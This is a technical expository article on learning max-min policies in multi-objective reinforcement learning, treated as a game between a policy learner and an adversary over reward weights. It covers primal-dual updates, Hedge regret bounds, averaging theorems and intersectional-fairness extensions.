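# Primal-dual and gradient algorithms for learning max-min policies with function approximation

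## Max-min learning as a game between a policy and an adversary

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule an agent uses to pick actions, to maximize the total reward the agent collects over time. Many tasks have several rewards. For example, a traffic light controller at a junction should keep waiting times short on every road, but a longer green phase for one road means a longer queue on another. The simplest approach is to add the rewards with fixed weights, but a policy can then do very well on the total while one road hardly ever gets a green light.

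A max-min policy maximizes the lowest of its expected returns across the reward functions, so a high return on one cannot make up for a low return on another. The criterion also suits jobs that finish only when their last part does. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a computing job split across several machines, where the slowest subtask determines the finishing time.

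One family of algorithms treats finding a max-min policy as a game. A learner updates the policy to do well on a weighted mixture of the rewards, while an adversary shifts the weights towards whichever reward the policy does worst on.

### Why the minimum defeats ordinary dynamic programming

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Here it has $K$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$ instead of one. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected discounted return under reward $k$ is

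$$J_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_k(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The $K$ numbers $J_1(\pi),\dots,J_K(\pi)$ form the return vector of the policy. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{1\le k\le K} J_k(\pi).$$

With a single reward $r$, dynamic programming solves an MDP state by state. The optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

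and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it. This works because returns are additive: whatever the agent has collected so far is a constant, with no bearing on which continuation is best. A weighted sum keeps the property. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, $\sum_k w_k J_k(\pi)$ is just the return of the single reward $\sum_k w_k r_k$, so fixed weights turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP.

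The minimum of a total reward vector can differ from the sum of the minima at each step. If an agent receives rewards $(3,0)$ at one step and $(0,3)$ at the next, the total without discounting is $(3,3)$, and its minimum is 3. The minimum at each step is 0, so the minima add up to 0. The survey uses the same rewards with the Tchebycheff function, a close relative of the minimum that penalizes the largest shortfall from a target. With the target at $(3,3)$, scoring the total gives 0, while scoring each step and adding the scores gives −3.03.

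The best action in one starting state can also depend on what happens in another. Suppose a coin flip puts the agent in state A, where it can choose between returns of $(3,0)$ and $(1,1)$, or in state B, where it always gets $(0,3)$. For A alone, $(1,1)$ is better because its minimum is 1 rather than 0. Over both starting states, though, $(3,0)$ is better, because choosing it in A gives expected returns of $(1.5,1.5)$, while choosing $(1,1)$ gives $(0.5,2)$. The Bellman equation for A doesn't include B's returns unless the agent can reach B from A.

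### One decision, three actions

A smaller example is enough for most of what follows. The agent chooses once among three actions. Action $a_1$ gives the reward vector $(3,0)$, $a_2$ gives $(0,3)$ and $a_3$ gives $(1,1)$. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) take this example from the survey and use a repeated version in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent faces the same choice forever and every return is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

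| Choice | Return vector | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| $a_1$ or $a_2$, half the time each | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |

The best deterministic choice is $a_3$, with a lowest return of 1, but a randomized policy can do better. If the policy picks the three actions with probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$, its expected returns are $3p_1+p_3$ and $3p_2+p_3$. The smaller of the two cannot exceed their average, which is $(3-p_3)/2$. So no policy can guarantee more than 1.5, and only the even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$ reaches it.

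The last column of the table shows a different objective that is easy to confuse with this one. The expected minimum takes the lowest of the $K$ returns within each episode and then averages over episodes. By Jensen's inequality it can never exceed the minimum of the expected returns:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k\sum_t\gamma^t r_k(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \le\ \min_k\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_k(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

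The surrogate is therefore a lower bound, but maximizing it can lead to the wrong policy. Each play of the even mixture yields 0 on one of the rewards, so its expected minimum is 0 and the surrogate is higher for $a_3$.

Either objective can be appropriate, depending on the application. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) writes the two in general form as $u(\mathbb{E}[\rho])$ and $\mathbb{E}[u(\rho)]$, where $\rho$ is the vector of returns in one episode and $u$ is any utility function, such as the minimum. A patient who undergoes a treatment once has good reason to care about the worst outcome within that episode. For a traffic controller that runs every day, long-run averages per road are more natural, and max-min policies concern those averages.

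Byeon and colleagues list several earlier methods that optimize the expected minimum because a Bellman update for the minimum expected return is hard to build. This substitution can also stall learning. One such method, as Park and colleagues describe it, learns a value $Q_k(s,a)$ for each reward and updates towards $\max_{a'}\min_k[r_k+\gamma Q_k(s',a')]$. If all values start at zero and the rewards come from collecting different kinds of object, the inner minimum stays at zero and the agent learns nothing until it happens to collect every kind.

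### From a minimum to an adversary

The game comes from an elementary identity. For any numbers $x_1,\dots,x_K$,

$$\min_k x_k=\min_{w\in\Delta}\sum_k w_k x_k,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of $K$ non-negative weights that sum to one. A weighted average never falls below its smallest entry, and putting all the weight on that entry attains it. The max-min problem therefore has the same value as

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w\in\Delta}\ \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi).$$

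This game gives each player a manageable problem. For fixed weights, the learner faces an ordinary MDP with reward $\sum_k w_k r_k$, while the adversary needs only the $K$ returns of a fixed policy to choose the weights.

The adversary chooses the weights $w$ to minimize $L(w)=\max_\pi\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi)$, the best score the learner can reach against them. Each policy's score is linear in $w$, and $L$ is the maximum of these scores, so $L$ is convex. Park and colleagues prove this, and also that $L$ is piecewise linear when states and actions are finite. In the example, $L(w)=\max(3w_1,3w_2,1)$, which reaches its minimum, the max-min value of 1.5, at $w=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

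Action $a_3$ is never the learner's best reply, because for any weights, $a_1$ or $a_2$ scores at least 1.5 on the mixed reward and $a_3$ scores only 1. At the adversary's optimal weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie. An algorithm that finds these weights exactly and returns an optimal deterministic policy for them will therefore choose $a_1$ or $a_2$, and its lowest return will be 0. Park and colleagues call this indeterminacy. The correct weights determine the value of the game but not the policy, so the algorithm has to get the mixture some other way. If the adversary always moves all its weight to the currently worst reward, the learner switches between $a_1$ and $a_2$ forever. A later section analyzes this cycle.

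The even mixture together with the weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is a saddle point: neither player can gain by changing alone. Against these weights no policy scores above 1.5, and against this policy all weights give exactly 1.5. The Nash gap measures how far a pair $(\pi,w)$ is from such a point, by adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply:

$$\Big[L(w)-\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi)\Big]+\Big[\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi)-\min_k J_k(\pi)\Big]=L(w)-\min_k J_k(\pi).$$

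Since $L(w)$ is never below the max-min value, a Nash gap of 0.1 guarantees that the policy's lowest return is within 0.1 of the best possible. The pair of $a_1$ and the weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ has a gap of 1.5, even though the weights are optimal.

At a saddle point, the adversary puts weight only on the rewards with the lowest return. Often all the returns are equal, because the learner can usually raise the lowest one at the expense of the others until they are. But they can also stay unequal, as in a maze from Park and colleagues with one object of the first type and three of the second, where collecting everything is best for both rewards. The criterion compares unscaled returns, so multiplying one reward function by two generally changes which policy is max-min optimal.

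### The same game from a Lagrangian

A standard device for removing a minimum is to introduce a floor $c$ and raise it as far as possible:

$$\max_{\pi,\,c}\ c\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\ge c\ \text{ for every } k.$$

Attaching a multiplier $w_k\ge 0$ to each constraint gives the Lagrangian

$$c+\sum_k w_k\big(J_k(\pi)-c\big)=c\Big(1-\sum_k w_k\Big)+\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi).$$

The floor $c$ can be any real number. If the multipliers sum to less than one, letting $c$ grow makes the expression infinite, and if they sum to more than one, letting $c$ go to minus infinity does the same. The minimizing player must therefore choose multipliers that sum to one. The first term then vanishes, leaving $\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi)$, the payoff of the game above. So the adversary's weights are Lagrange multipliers, and algorithms for the game are primal-dual methods, which update the policy (the primal variable)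 and the multipliers (the dual variables) together or in alternation.

Constrained MDPs, which maximize one return while keeping others above given thresholds, lead to a similar game with one difference. The thresholds are fixed, there is no free floor, and nothing forces the multipliers to sum to one. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), for instance, a single multiplier $\nu$ prices a cost $J_C$ with limit $b$, and the algorithm updates it by

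$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu+\eta_\nu(J_C(\pi)-b)\big),$$

with step size $\eta_\nu$. This multiplier can grow without limit for as long as the policy violates the constraint. Max-min weights can't, and the mixed reward always stays within the range of the original ones. Byeon and colleagues point to a further advantage: because the weights form a probability distribution, an entropy bonus on them leads to a closed-form update with no projection step.

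### Why the players can swap their order

In any such game the max-min value is at most the min-max value, because the player who moves second can respond to the first. The difference is the duality gap. In this game it is zero if the learner may use every randomized policy, though restricting the learner to a smaller class of policies can reopen it. The reason becomes visible after a change of variables. Instead of the policy, consider its discounted state-action frequencies

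$$d(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Returns are linear in these frequencies: $J_k=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$. A table of non-negative numbers $d$ belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies the flow equations

$$\sum_{a'}d(s',a')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

These are linear too, so the valid tables form a bounded convex set, and $\pi(a|s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$ recovers the policy. The payoff $\sum_k w_k\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)r_k(s,a)$ is linear in $d$ for fixed $w$ and linear in $w$ for fixed $d$, and both players choose from closed, bounded convex sets. The two values are therefore equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Park and colleagues derive the same equality from linear programming duality. It still holds with an entropy bonus for the policy, since the bonus is concave in $d$.

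The change of variables matters because returns are not concave in the policy itself. Suppose an agent faces two states in a row. In each it goes right with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves, and it earns a reward of 1 only by going right twice. Ignoring discounting, the return is $p^2$. The policies $p=0$ and $p=1$ have returns of 0 and 1, but the policy halfway between them has a return of only 1/4. Averaging the frequencies of the two policies instead gives a policy that goes right half the time in the first state and always in the second, since only the $p=1$ policy reaches the second state. Its return is 1/2, the average of the two original returns. A proof that works with frequencies can therefore use convexity, but a gradient method that updates policy parameters needs a separate convergence argument.

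### The updates

A typical algorithm runs the current policy, estimates its return vector, slightly improves the policy on the mixed reward $\sum_k w_kr_k$, slightly adjusts the weights $w$, and repeats. Nearly all such algorithms use the components below. $Q_w^\pi(s,a)$ denotes the expected discounted return of the mixed reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

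**Policy gradient.** The learner represents its policy by parameters $\theta$ and moves them in the direction that raises the mixed return. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction as

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi_\theta)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_w^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

An algorithm can estimate the right-hand side from sampled episodes without knowing the transition probabilities.

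**Natural policy gradient.** The same change in $\theta$ can barely affect the policy at one point and overturn it at another. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by measuring step length through the change in action probabilities:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,F(\theta_t)^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi_{\theta_t}),\qquad F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta^{\top}\big].$$

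Here $t$ counts updates, $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the Fisher information matrix averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. If the policy has one softmax parameter for each state-action pair, the update makes $\pi_{t+1}(a|s)$ proportional to $\pi_t(a|s)\exp\big(\tfrac{\eta}{1-\gamma}Q_w^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big)$, so actions with higher values gain probability relative to the others.

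**Mirror descent.** A mirror descent step follows the gradient but pays a penalty for moving away from the current point, measured by some chosen divergence. With the KL divergence as penalty and step size $\lambda$, the adversary's step is

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\Big\{\lambda\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,w_t)\Big\},\quad\text{so}\quad w_{t+1,k}\propto w_{t,k}\,e^{-\lambda J_k(\pi_t)}.$$

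Suppose the weights in the example are even and the learner plays $a_1$, with returns $(3,0)$. A step with $\lambda=0.5$ moves the weights to about $(0.18,0.82)$, which puts most of the weight, but not all of it, on the reward with zero return. The natural policy gradient update for softmax policies has the same form, except that it updates a distribution over actions in each state instead of a single distribution over rewards.

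**Entropy regularization.** Both players can receive a bonus for randomness, which changes the game to

$$\max_\pi\min_{w\in\Delta}\ \sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi)+\tau\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]-\tau_w H(w),\qquad H(w)=-\sum_k w_k\log w_k.$$

The minus sign before $\tau_w$ makes that term a bonus for the adversary, which minimizes. The learner's best reply to fixed weights is now a Boltzmann policy proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $Q$ includes the entropy bonus, and a soft maximum replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. The soft maximum of $n$ numbers exceeds the true maximum by at most $\log n$ when $\tau = 1$ (*Soft Q(λ)*, 2026), and by at most $\tau\log n$ in general.

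This bonus also resolves the indeterminacy. Park and colleagues derive that the regularized solution in the example plays $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\tau)})$ each. At $\tau=1$ that is 0.38 each, leaving 0.23 for the inferior $a_3$, and the lowest expected return is 1.38. At $\tau=0.1$ the lowest expected return is 1.498. The adversary's best reply to a fixed return vector is $w_k\propto e^{-J_k/\tau_w}$, so with $\tau_w=1$, returns of $(3,0)$ give weights of about $(0.05,0.95)$ instead of $(0,1)$. Either bonus biases the solution, but Byeon and colleagues show that the bias shrinks in proportion to $\tau$ and $\tau_w$.

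**Average- and last-iterate convergence.** Let $x_1,x_2,\dots$ be the policies (or weights) that training produces and $x^*$ the solution. Average-iterate convergence means $\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x_t\to x^*$ as $T$ grows. Last-iterate convergence means $x_t\to x^*$, which is stronger. If a learner alternates forever between $a_1$ and $a_2$, its average converges to the even mixture, but each policy it produces has a lowest return of 0.

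For MDPs with more than one decision, the average has to be of the policies' state-action frequencies. The simplest way to get it is to store all the policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode. Averaging neural network parameters doesn't produce this average, and storing thousands of networks is inconvenient, which is much of the reason last-iterate results are useful.

Proofs of average-iterate convergence usually go through regret, a player's total loss over all rounds compared with the best single choice in hindsight. For the adversary that is

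$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_k w_{t,k}J_k(\pi_t)-\min_{w\in\Delta}\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi_t).$$

Some of these proofs also assume a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns a near-optimal policy for any single reward the adversary constructs.

### Large state spaces

If the MDP is small and fully known, these methods are unnecessary. The floor formulation, written in terms of the frequencies $d$, is a linear program, so a standard solver can find the max-min policy directly. But the program has a variable for every state-action pair and requires every transition probability. A junction with 16 lanes and 0 to 20 cars in each has $21^{16}$ configurations, about $1.4\times10^{21}$.

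Sampling removes the need to know the transition probabilities, but not the dependence on the number of states. An algorithm is tabular if it keeps a separate entry for each state and action. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) considers tabular algorithms that may query a simulator at any state and action, and asks how many queries they need to produce a near-optimal policy for every mixture of $K$ known rewards. Those mixtures are exactly the rewards that an adversary can present to the learner. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer is

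$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{|S|,\log(eK)\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. Adding rewards costs little, since $K$ enters through a logarithm at most. The number of states enters in direct proportion, and the bound is nearly tight, so no cleverer tabular method can avoid it.

Function approximation replaces the table's separate entries with shared parameters. A linear model represents values as $Q_k(s,a)\approx\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_k$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features, such as queue lengths, much shorter than the list of states. A neural network learns its features from data. In both cases, experience in one state changes the estimates for similar states. This makes learning feasible for states the agent has never visited, but it also introduces errors that a table would not have.

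Most of the updates carry over with substitutions. Byeon and colleagues note that the natural policy gradient remains easy to compute with linear models, but that the Fisher matrix takes too much computation for neural networks. Their deep version instead uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that clips each update to keep the action probabilities from changing much. A single value network with $K$ outputs estimates all the returns, and the algorithm combines those outputs using the current weights. The adversary's formula is unchanged but now uses estimated returns, so an error in the value network can make the adversary shift weight to a reward on which the policy is doing well.

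## Proofs that the average of many policies is max-min optimal

The simplest convergence proofs for this game apply to a mixture of all the policies the learner produced during training, not to the final policy. They assume that the learner nearly solves every single-reward problem the adversary sets and that the adversary has low regret.

### The theorem and its proof

Training runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the adversary announces weights $w_t$. The learner sees them and returns a policy $\pi_t$ whose mixed return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

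$$\sum_k w_{t,k}J_k(\pi_t)\ \ge\ L(w_t)-\varepsilon.$$

The adversary then observes the return vector of $\pi_t$ and uses it to choose $w_{t+1}$. Let $\bar w$ be the average of all the weights. Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that draws one of the $T$ policies at the start of each episode, each with equal probability, and follows it to the end. If the adversary's regret is $\mathrm{Reg}_T$, then

$$L(\bar w)-\min_k J_k(\bar\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}+\varepsilon.$$

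The left-hand side is the Nash gap of the averaged pair, so the mixture's lowest return is within $\mathrm{Reg}_T/T+\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The proof takes three steps. The return vector of the mixture is the average of the individual return vectors, so by the definition of regret its lowest return equals the average payoff over the rounds minus $\mathrm{Reg}_T/T$. The payoff in round $t$ is at least $L(w_t)-\varepsilon$, because the learner nearly best-responds. And $L$ is convex, so the average of the $L(w_t)$ is at least $L(\bar w)$. Together,

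$$\min_k J_k(\bar\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t,k}w_{t,k}J_k(\pi_t)-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}\ \ge\ \frac1T\sum_t L(w_t)-\varepsilon-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}\ \ge\ L(\bar w)-\varepsilon-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}.$$

The proof doesn't depend on the number of states or on whether the policies are tables or neural networks. If the network can represent only some policies, the theorem still holds with $L(w)$ as the best score within that class, and the mixture is near-optimal among mixtures of policies from the class. The difficulty of reinforcement learning affects the guarantee only through $\varepsilon$. More rounds do not reduce $\varepsilon$, so if the learner falls 0.5 short in every round, the error can still be 0.5 after a million rounds.

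### Counting the rounds

The adversary can get low regret from the multiplicative update $w_{t+1,k}\propto w_{t,k}e^{-\lambda J_k(\pi_t)}$, which the literature on online learning calls Hedge. Suppose all returns lie in $[0,R]$ and the weights start out equal. The regret bound follows from tracking the sum

$$Z_t=\sum_k \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{s<t}J_k(\pi_s)\Big),$$

which starts at $Z_1=K$. Round $t$ multiplies it by $\sum_k w_{t,k}e^{-\lambda J_k(\pi_t)}$. By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of this factor is at most $-\lambda\sum_k w_{t,k}J_k(\pi_t)+\lambda^2R^2/8$. At the end, the sum is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the reward with the lowest total return. Comparing the two bounds on $\ln Z_{T+1}$ gives

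$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda R^2T}{8}.$$

A small step size makes the first term large, because the adversary takes long to find the worst reward. A large step size makes the adversary overreact, which the second term measures. The best compromise is $\lambda=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}/R$, and it gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\ \le\ R\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}.$$

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes this bound, for $R=1$, to Freund and Schapire. Dividing the bound by $T$ shows that $T=R^2\ln K/(2\delta^2)$ rounds are enough for an average regret of at most $\delta$.

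With 16 rewards, returns between 0 and 10, and a target accuracy of 0.1, the number of rounds is $100\times2.77/0.02$, or about 13,900, and the step size is 0.004. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem, since the learner has to train until it is nearly optimal for the new mixed reward. If each training run took ten minutes, the whole procedure would take more than three months.

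Increasing the number of rewards from 16 to a million raises the number of rounds only fivefold, to about 69,000. Tightening the accuracy target has a much larger effect, and a target of 0.01 would need 1.4 million rounds.

Part of this count comes from the proof rather than the problem. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) prove a simpler bound, $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ for losses in $[0,1]$, which would put the count at 55,000 for the same algorithm. However, *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm has worst-case regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{T\log K}$, so a better proof could not improve the growth rate.

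That worst case allows any sequence of returns, but a learner that best-responds can produce only some of them. In the three-action example, with rewards $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$, the learner starts with $a_1$. The weights then shift towards the second reward, the learner chooses $a_2$, and the weights become equal again. After 101 rounds of alternating this way, the mixture's lowest return is 1.485, against an optimum of 1.5. The general bound guarantees the same accuracy only after about 14,000 rounds.

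### From apprenticeship learning to convex constraints

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied this argument to an agent that watches an expert and knows only that the expert's reward is a weighted average of certain features, with unknown weights. In their game, an adversary picks the weights, the agent picks a mixture of policies, and the payoff is the agent's return minus the expert's. They also treated the case without an expert, where the payoff is $\sum_k w_kJ_k$, with one reward per feature, and the solution is a max-min policy. The number of rounds they need has the form above with a larger constant.

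They used a driving simulator to test the version without an expert, with one feature for avoiding collisions, one for staying on the road and one for speed. The car drove at medium speed and never collided or left the road. The max-min criterion did not require that speed, because the speed feature ranged from 0.5 to 1 and the two safety features from 0 to 0.5. Speed could therefore never be strictly the lowest return, and every safe policy was equally good. The preference for speed probably came from the multiplicative weights, which never reach zero.

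Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, extended the method to any convex set of acceptable return vectors, using online gradient descent for the adversary. A max-min problem can be solved this way by using the set of vectors whose entries are all at least $c$ and searching for the largest $c$ that some mixture can reach. Their theorem shows that if the learner falls $\varepsilon_0$ short of optimal and each measured return vector is off by up to $\varepsilon_1$, the final bound contains a term $\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1$ that does not shrink with more rounds.

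They also found a way to do most rounds with little work. Their algorithm stores each policy with its estimated return vector, so when the weights change, it can check whether an old policy is good enough by computing a weighted sum. If none is, training starts from the best of them instead of from scratch. In a small grid world with rocks to avoid, an agent whose policies were neural networks with 8,704 parameters met its limit on crashes after about 8,000 steps of experience in total. At least on a task of this size, counting each round as a full training run greatly overstates the work.

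### More groups than an algorithm can list

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) considers problems where $K$ is exponentially large. Each state has $d$ yes-or-no attributes. A group $g$ is a set of states, with $g(s)=1$ if $s$ is in the group and $g(s)=0$ otherwise. A reward $r(s,a)$ goes to every group that contains $s$, so group $g$ has the reward function $r(s,a)\,g(s)$.

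Suppose an agent distributes disaster relief and each state is a neighbourhood. Rural neighbourhoods and poor neighbourhoods can each do well on average while those that are both rural and poor get nothing. Protecting every such combination means treating each one as a separate group, and 30 attributes give over a billion combinations.

With a billion groups, multiplicative weights would have to compute a billion returns and update a billion weights in every round. The number of rounds would still be manageable, since $\ln K$ is only 20.8. Eaton and colleagues avoid listing every group by using an algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader. The adversary keeps a running total of the sampled reward in each state and adds random noise to each total. It then uses an optimization oracle to find the group with the lowest sum, and puts all its weight on that group.

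They pose the problem with a threshold: maximize total reward while every group receives at least $\alpha$. The adversary's weights can therefore sum to anything from zero to a constant $C$. Maximizing $\alpha$ instead of total reward gives the max-min problem. For tabular problems, they prove that the number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of states and only logarithmically with the number of groups. But ignoring the failure probability, their bound is $32C^2|S|^6$ divided by the squared accuracy, which is 3.2 billion rounds for ten states, $C=1$ and an accuracy of 0.1.

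This algorithm also differs from the one the theorem covers. The theorem requires the learner to respond to the adversary's weights, which for a randomized adversary are the probabilities of picking each group. In the pseudocode of the paper's February 2025 version, the learner responds only to the single group that the adversary drew. If the third action in the running example gave $(2,2)$, the max-min policy would be to always play $a_3$, for a lowest return of 2. But a learner that faces only one reward at a time would choose $a_1$ or $a_2$, which give 3, and never play $a_3$, so no mixture of its policies could have a lowest return above 1.5. The guarantee therefore appears to need an extra step, in which the adversary draws the noise many times per round and the learner responds to the average of the resulting weights.

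#### Separator sets and fictitious play

Adding noise to every state is impossible when there are too many to list, so Eaton and colleagues instead require a separator set, a small set of states that contains, for any two different groups, a state that belongs to one but not the other. If groups are defined by combinations of $d$ attributes, the $d$ states that each lack exactly one attribute form a separator set. For example, the state that lacks only "rural" is excluded from groups that require rural neighbourhoods and included in groups that don't. Any two different combinations differ in at least one attribute, so the state that lacks only that attribute belongs to exactly one of the two groups.

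The adversary then adds noise only to the separator states. This is enough because the noise only has to perturb different groups differently. The number of rounds grows with $d^{3/2}\log K$ and no longer depends on the number of states. When all $2^d$ combinations are groups, the growth is $d^{5/2}$. The method still needs the two oracles, which the paper describes as the main limitation. One has to solve a large reinforcement-learning problem in every round, and the other has to find the worst-off group among exponentially many.

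For groups without a small separator set, the paper instead uses fictitious play, where each player best-responds to the average of the other's past choices. It needs no noise and only one oracle call per player per round. Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in the limit, but Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that convergence can be exponentially slow if ties are broken unfavourably.

The no-regret theorem doesn't help here because putting all the weight on whatever was worst so far is follow-the-leader, whose regret grows linearly in the worst case, as *Adaptive Hedge* (2011) points out. In the running example, if the learner sees the weights first, it earns 3 in every round by responding to the adversary's current choice, while even weights would have limited it to 1.5. The adversary's regret then grows by 1.5 per round, and the bound on the Nash gap never falls below 1.5.

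Yet the mixture in this example is exactly right after every second round, because the learner alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Low regret is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Follow-the-leader can also have low regret without noise. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) bounds its regret by the number of times the leader changes, which is small if one group is clearly worst off for most of training.

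#### The graph experiment

Eaton and colleagues tested only the fictitious-play version. The agent moves along the edges of a randomly generated graph or stays where it is. The nodes fall into three groups by number of edges. The rewards per step are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with the highest for the best-connected nodes. An agent that maximizes total reward goes to one of those nodes and stays there, so the other two groups get almost nothing.

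Each group had to receive an average reward of at least 0.04 per step. In each round, value iteration computed the learner's policy, and the adversary estimated that policy's group rewards from 500 episodes. After a few rounds, the mixture of policies met the threshold for all three groups and continued to meet it for the rest of the run. Higher thresholds brought the groups' rewards closer together but lowered the total reward.

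The threshold was reasonably demanding. An agent's time shares in the three groups add up to one, so no policy can give every group more than $1/(1/0.1+1/0.2+1/0.3)\approx0.055$ per step. But the experiment uses value iteration rather than a neural network, which makes the best response essentially exact, so $\varepsilon$ was close to zero throughout. The paper suggests using deep reinforcement learning instead for larger problems but doesn't try it. The three groups also don't overlap, so the experiment doesn't test the main selling point, which is handling exponentially many overlapping groups.

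### What it means to get a mixture

The most obvious inconvenience of a mixture is storage. Keeping 13,900 policies takes about half a gigabyte with the small networks of Miryoosefi and colleagues, but would take 195 terabytes with a language model of seven billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter.

In principle, the algorithm doesn't have to keep every policy. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of vectors with $K$ entries is also a weighted average of at most $K+1$ of those vectors. After each round, the algorithm can therefore drop policies from its list and adjust the probabilities of the rest so that the average return vector stays the same. With 16 rewards, 17 networks are enough. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of training rounds.

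In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) store the adversary's past choices instead of past policies. Their adversary picks difficult conditions, such as an icy road, rather than reward weights. They train a single network with PPO on conditions drawn from the list of past worst cases, which is far smaller than a list of networks. A version of the averaging theorem with the players' roles exchanged motivates the design. The theorem applies to the average of the policies and assumes exact best responses and a convex-concave payoff. Yu and colleagues say that their neural policies may not satisfy these assumptions.

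#### Averaging the networks does not work

Averaging the parameters of the stored networks can produce a different policy even when the networks all represent the same one. For example, a network with two hidden units, input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,-1)$ computes $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the hidden units changes both pairs of weights to $(-1,1)$ but leaves the function unchanged. The average of these two networks has all weights equal to zero, so it outputs 0 for every input.

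Averaging the action probabilities in each state fails too. In the two-step example from the previous section, it gave a return of 1/4 where the mixture has 1/2. The correct average gives more weight in each state to the policies that visit it more often:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\sum_t d_t(s,a)}{\sum_t\sum_{a'}d_t(s,a')},$$

where $d_t$ is the table of discounted state-action frequencies of $\pi_t$. This single policy has exactly the same return vector as the mixture. For large state spaces, one way to approximate it is to run the mixture, record states and actions with discounted weights, and train one network to predict the actions. Any error in that network then adds to the error of the mixture.

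#### One draw can serve some reward badly

The guarantee holds only on average over draws. In the running example, every draw from the even mixture has a return of 0 on one of the rewards. Picking the best policy from the list doesn't help, because this is true of both $a_1$ and $a_2$.

Syed and Schapire remark that at least one policy in their mixture satisfies the same guarantee on its own. This is correct for their problem, which has a single true set of weights, because for any fixed weights some policy in the mixture must do at least as well as the average. But which policy does so depends on the weights, and a max-min policy has to do well for all weights at once.

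Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that individual policies can badly violate a group's threshold, and they propose a fix. Let $h_g=\alpha-J_g$ be the shortfall of group $g$. A surplus under one policy can ordinarily cancel a shortfall under another, so they replace $h_g$ with its positive part, $\max(0,h_g)$, which counts any surplus as zero.

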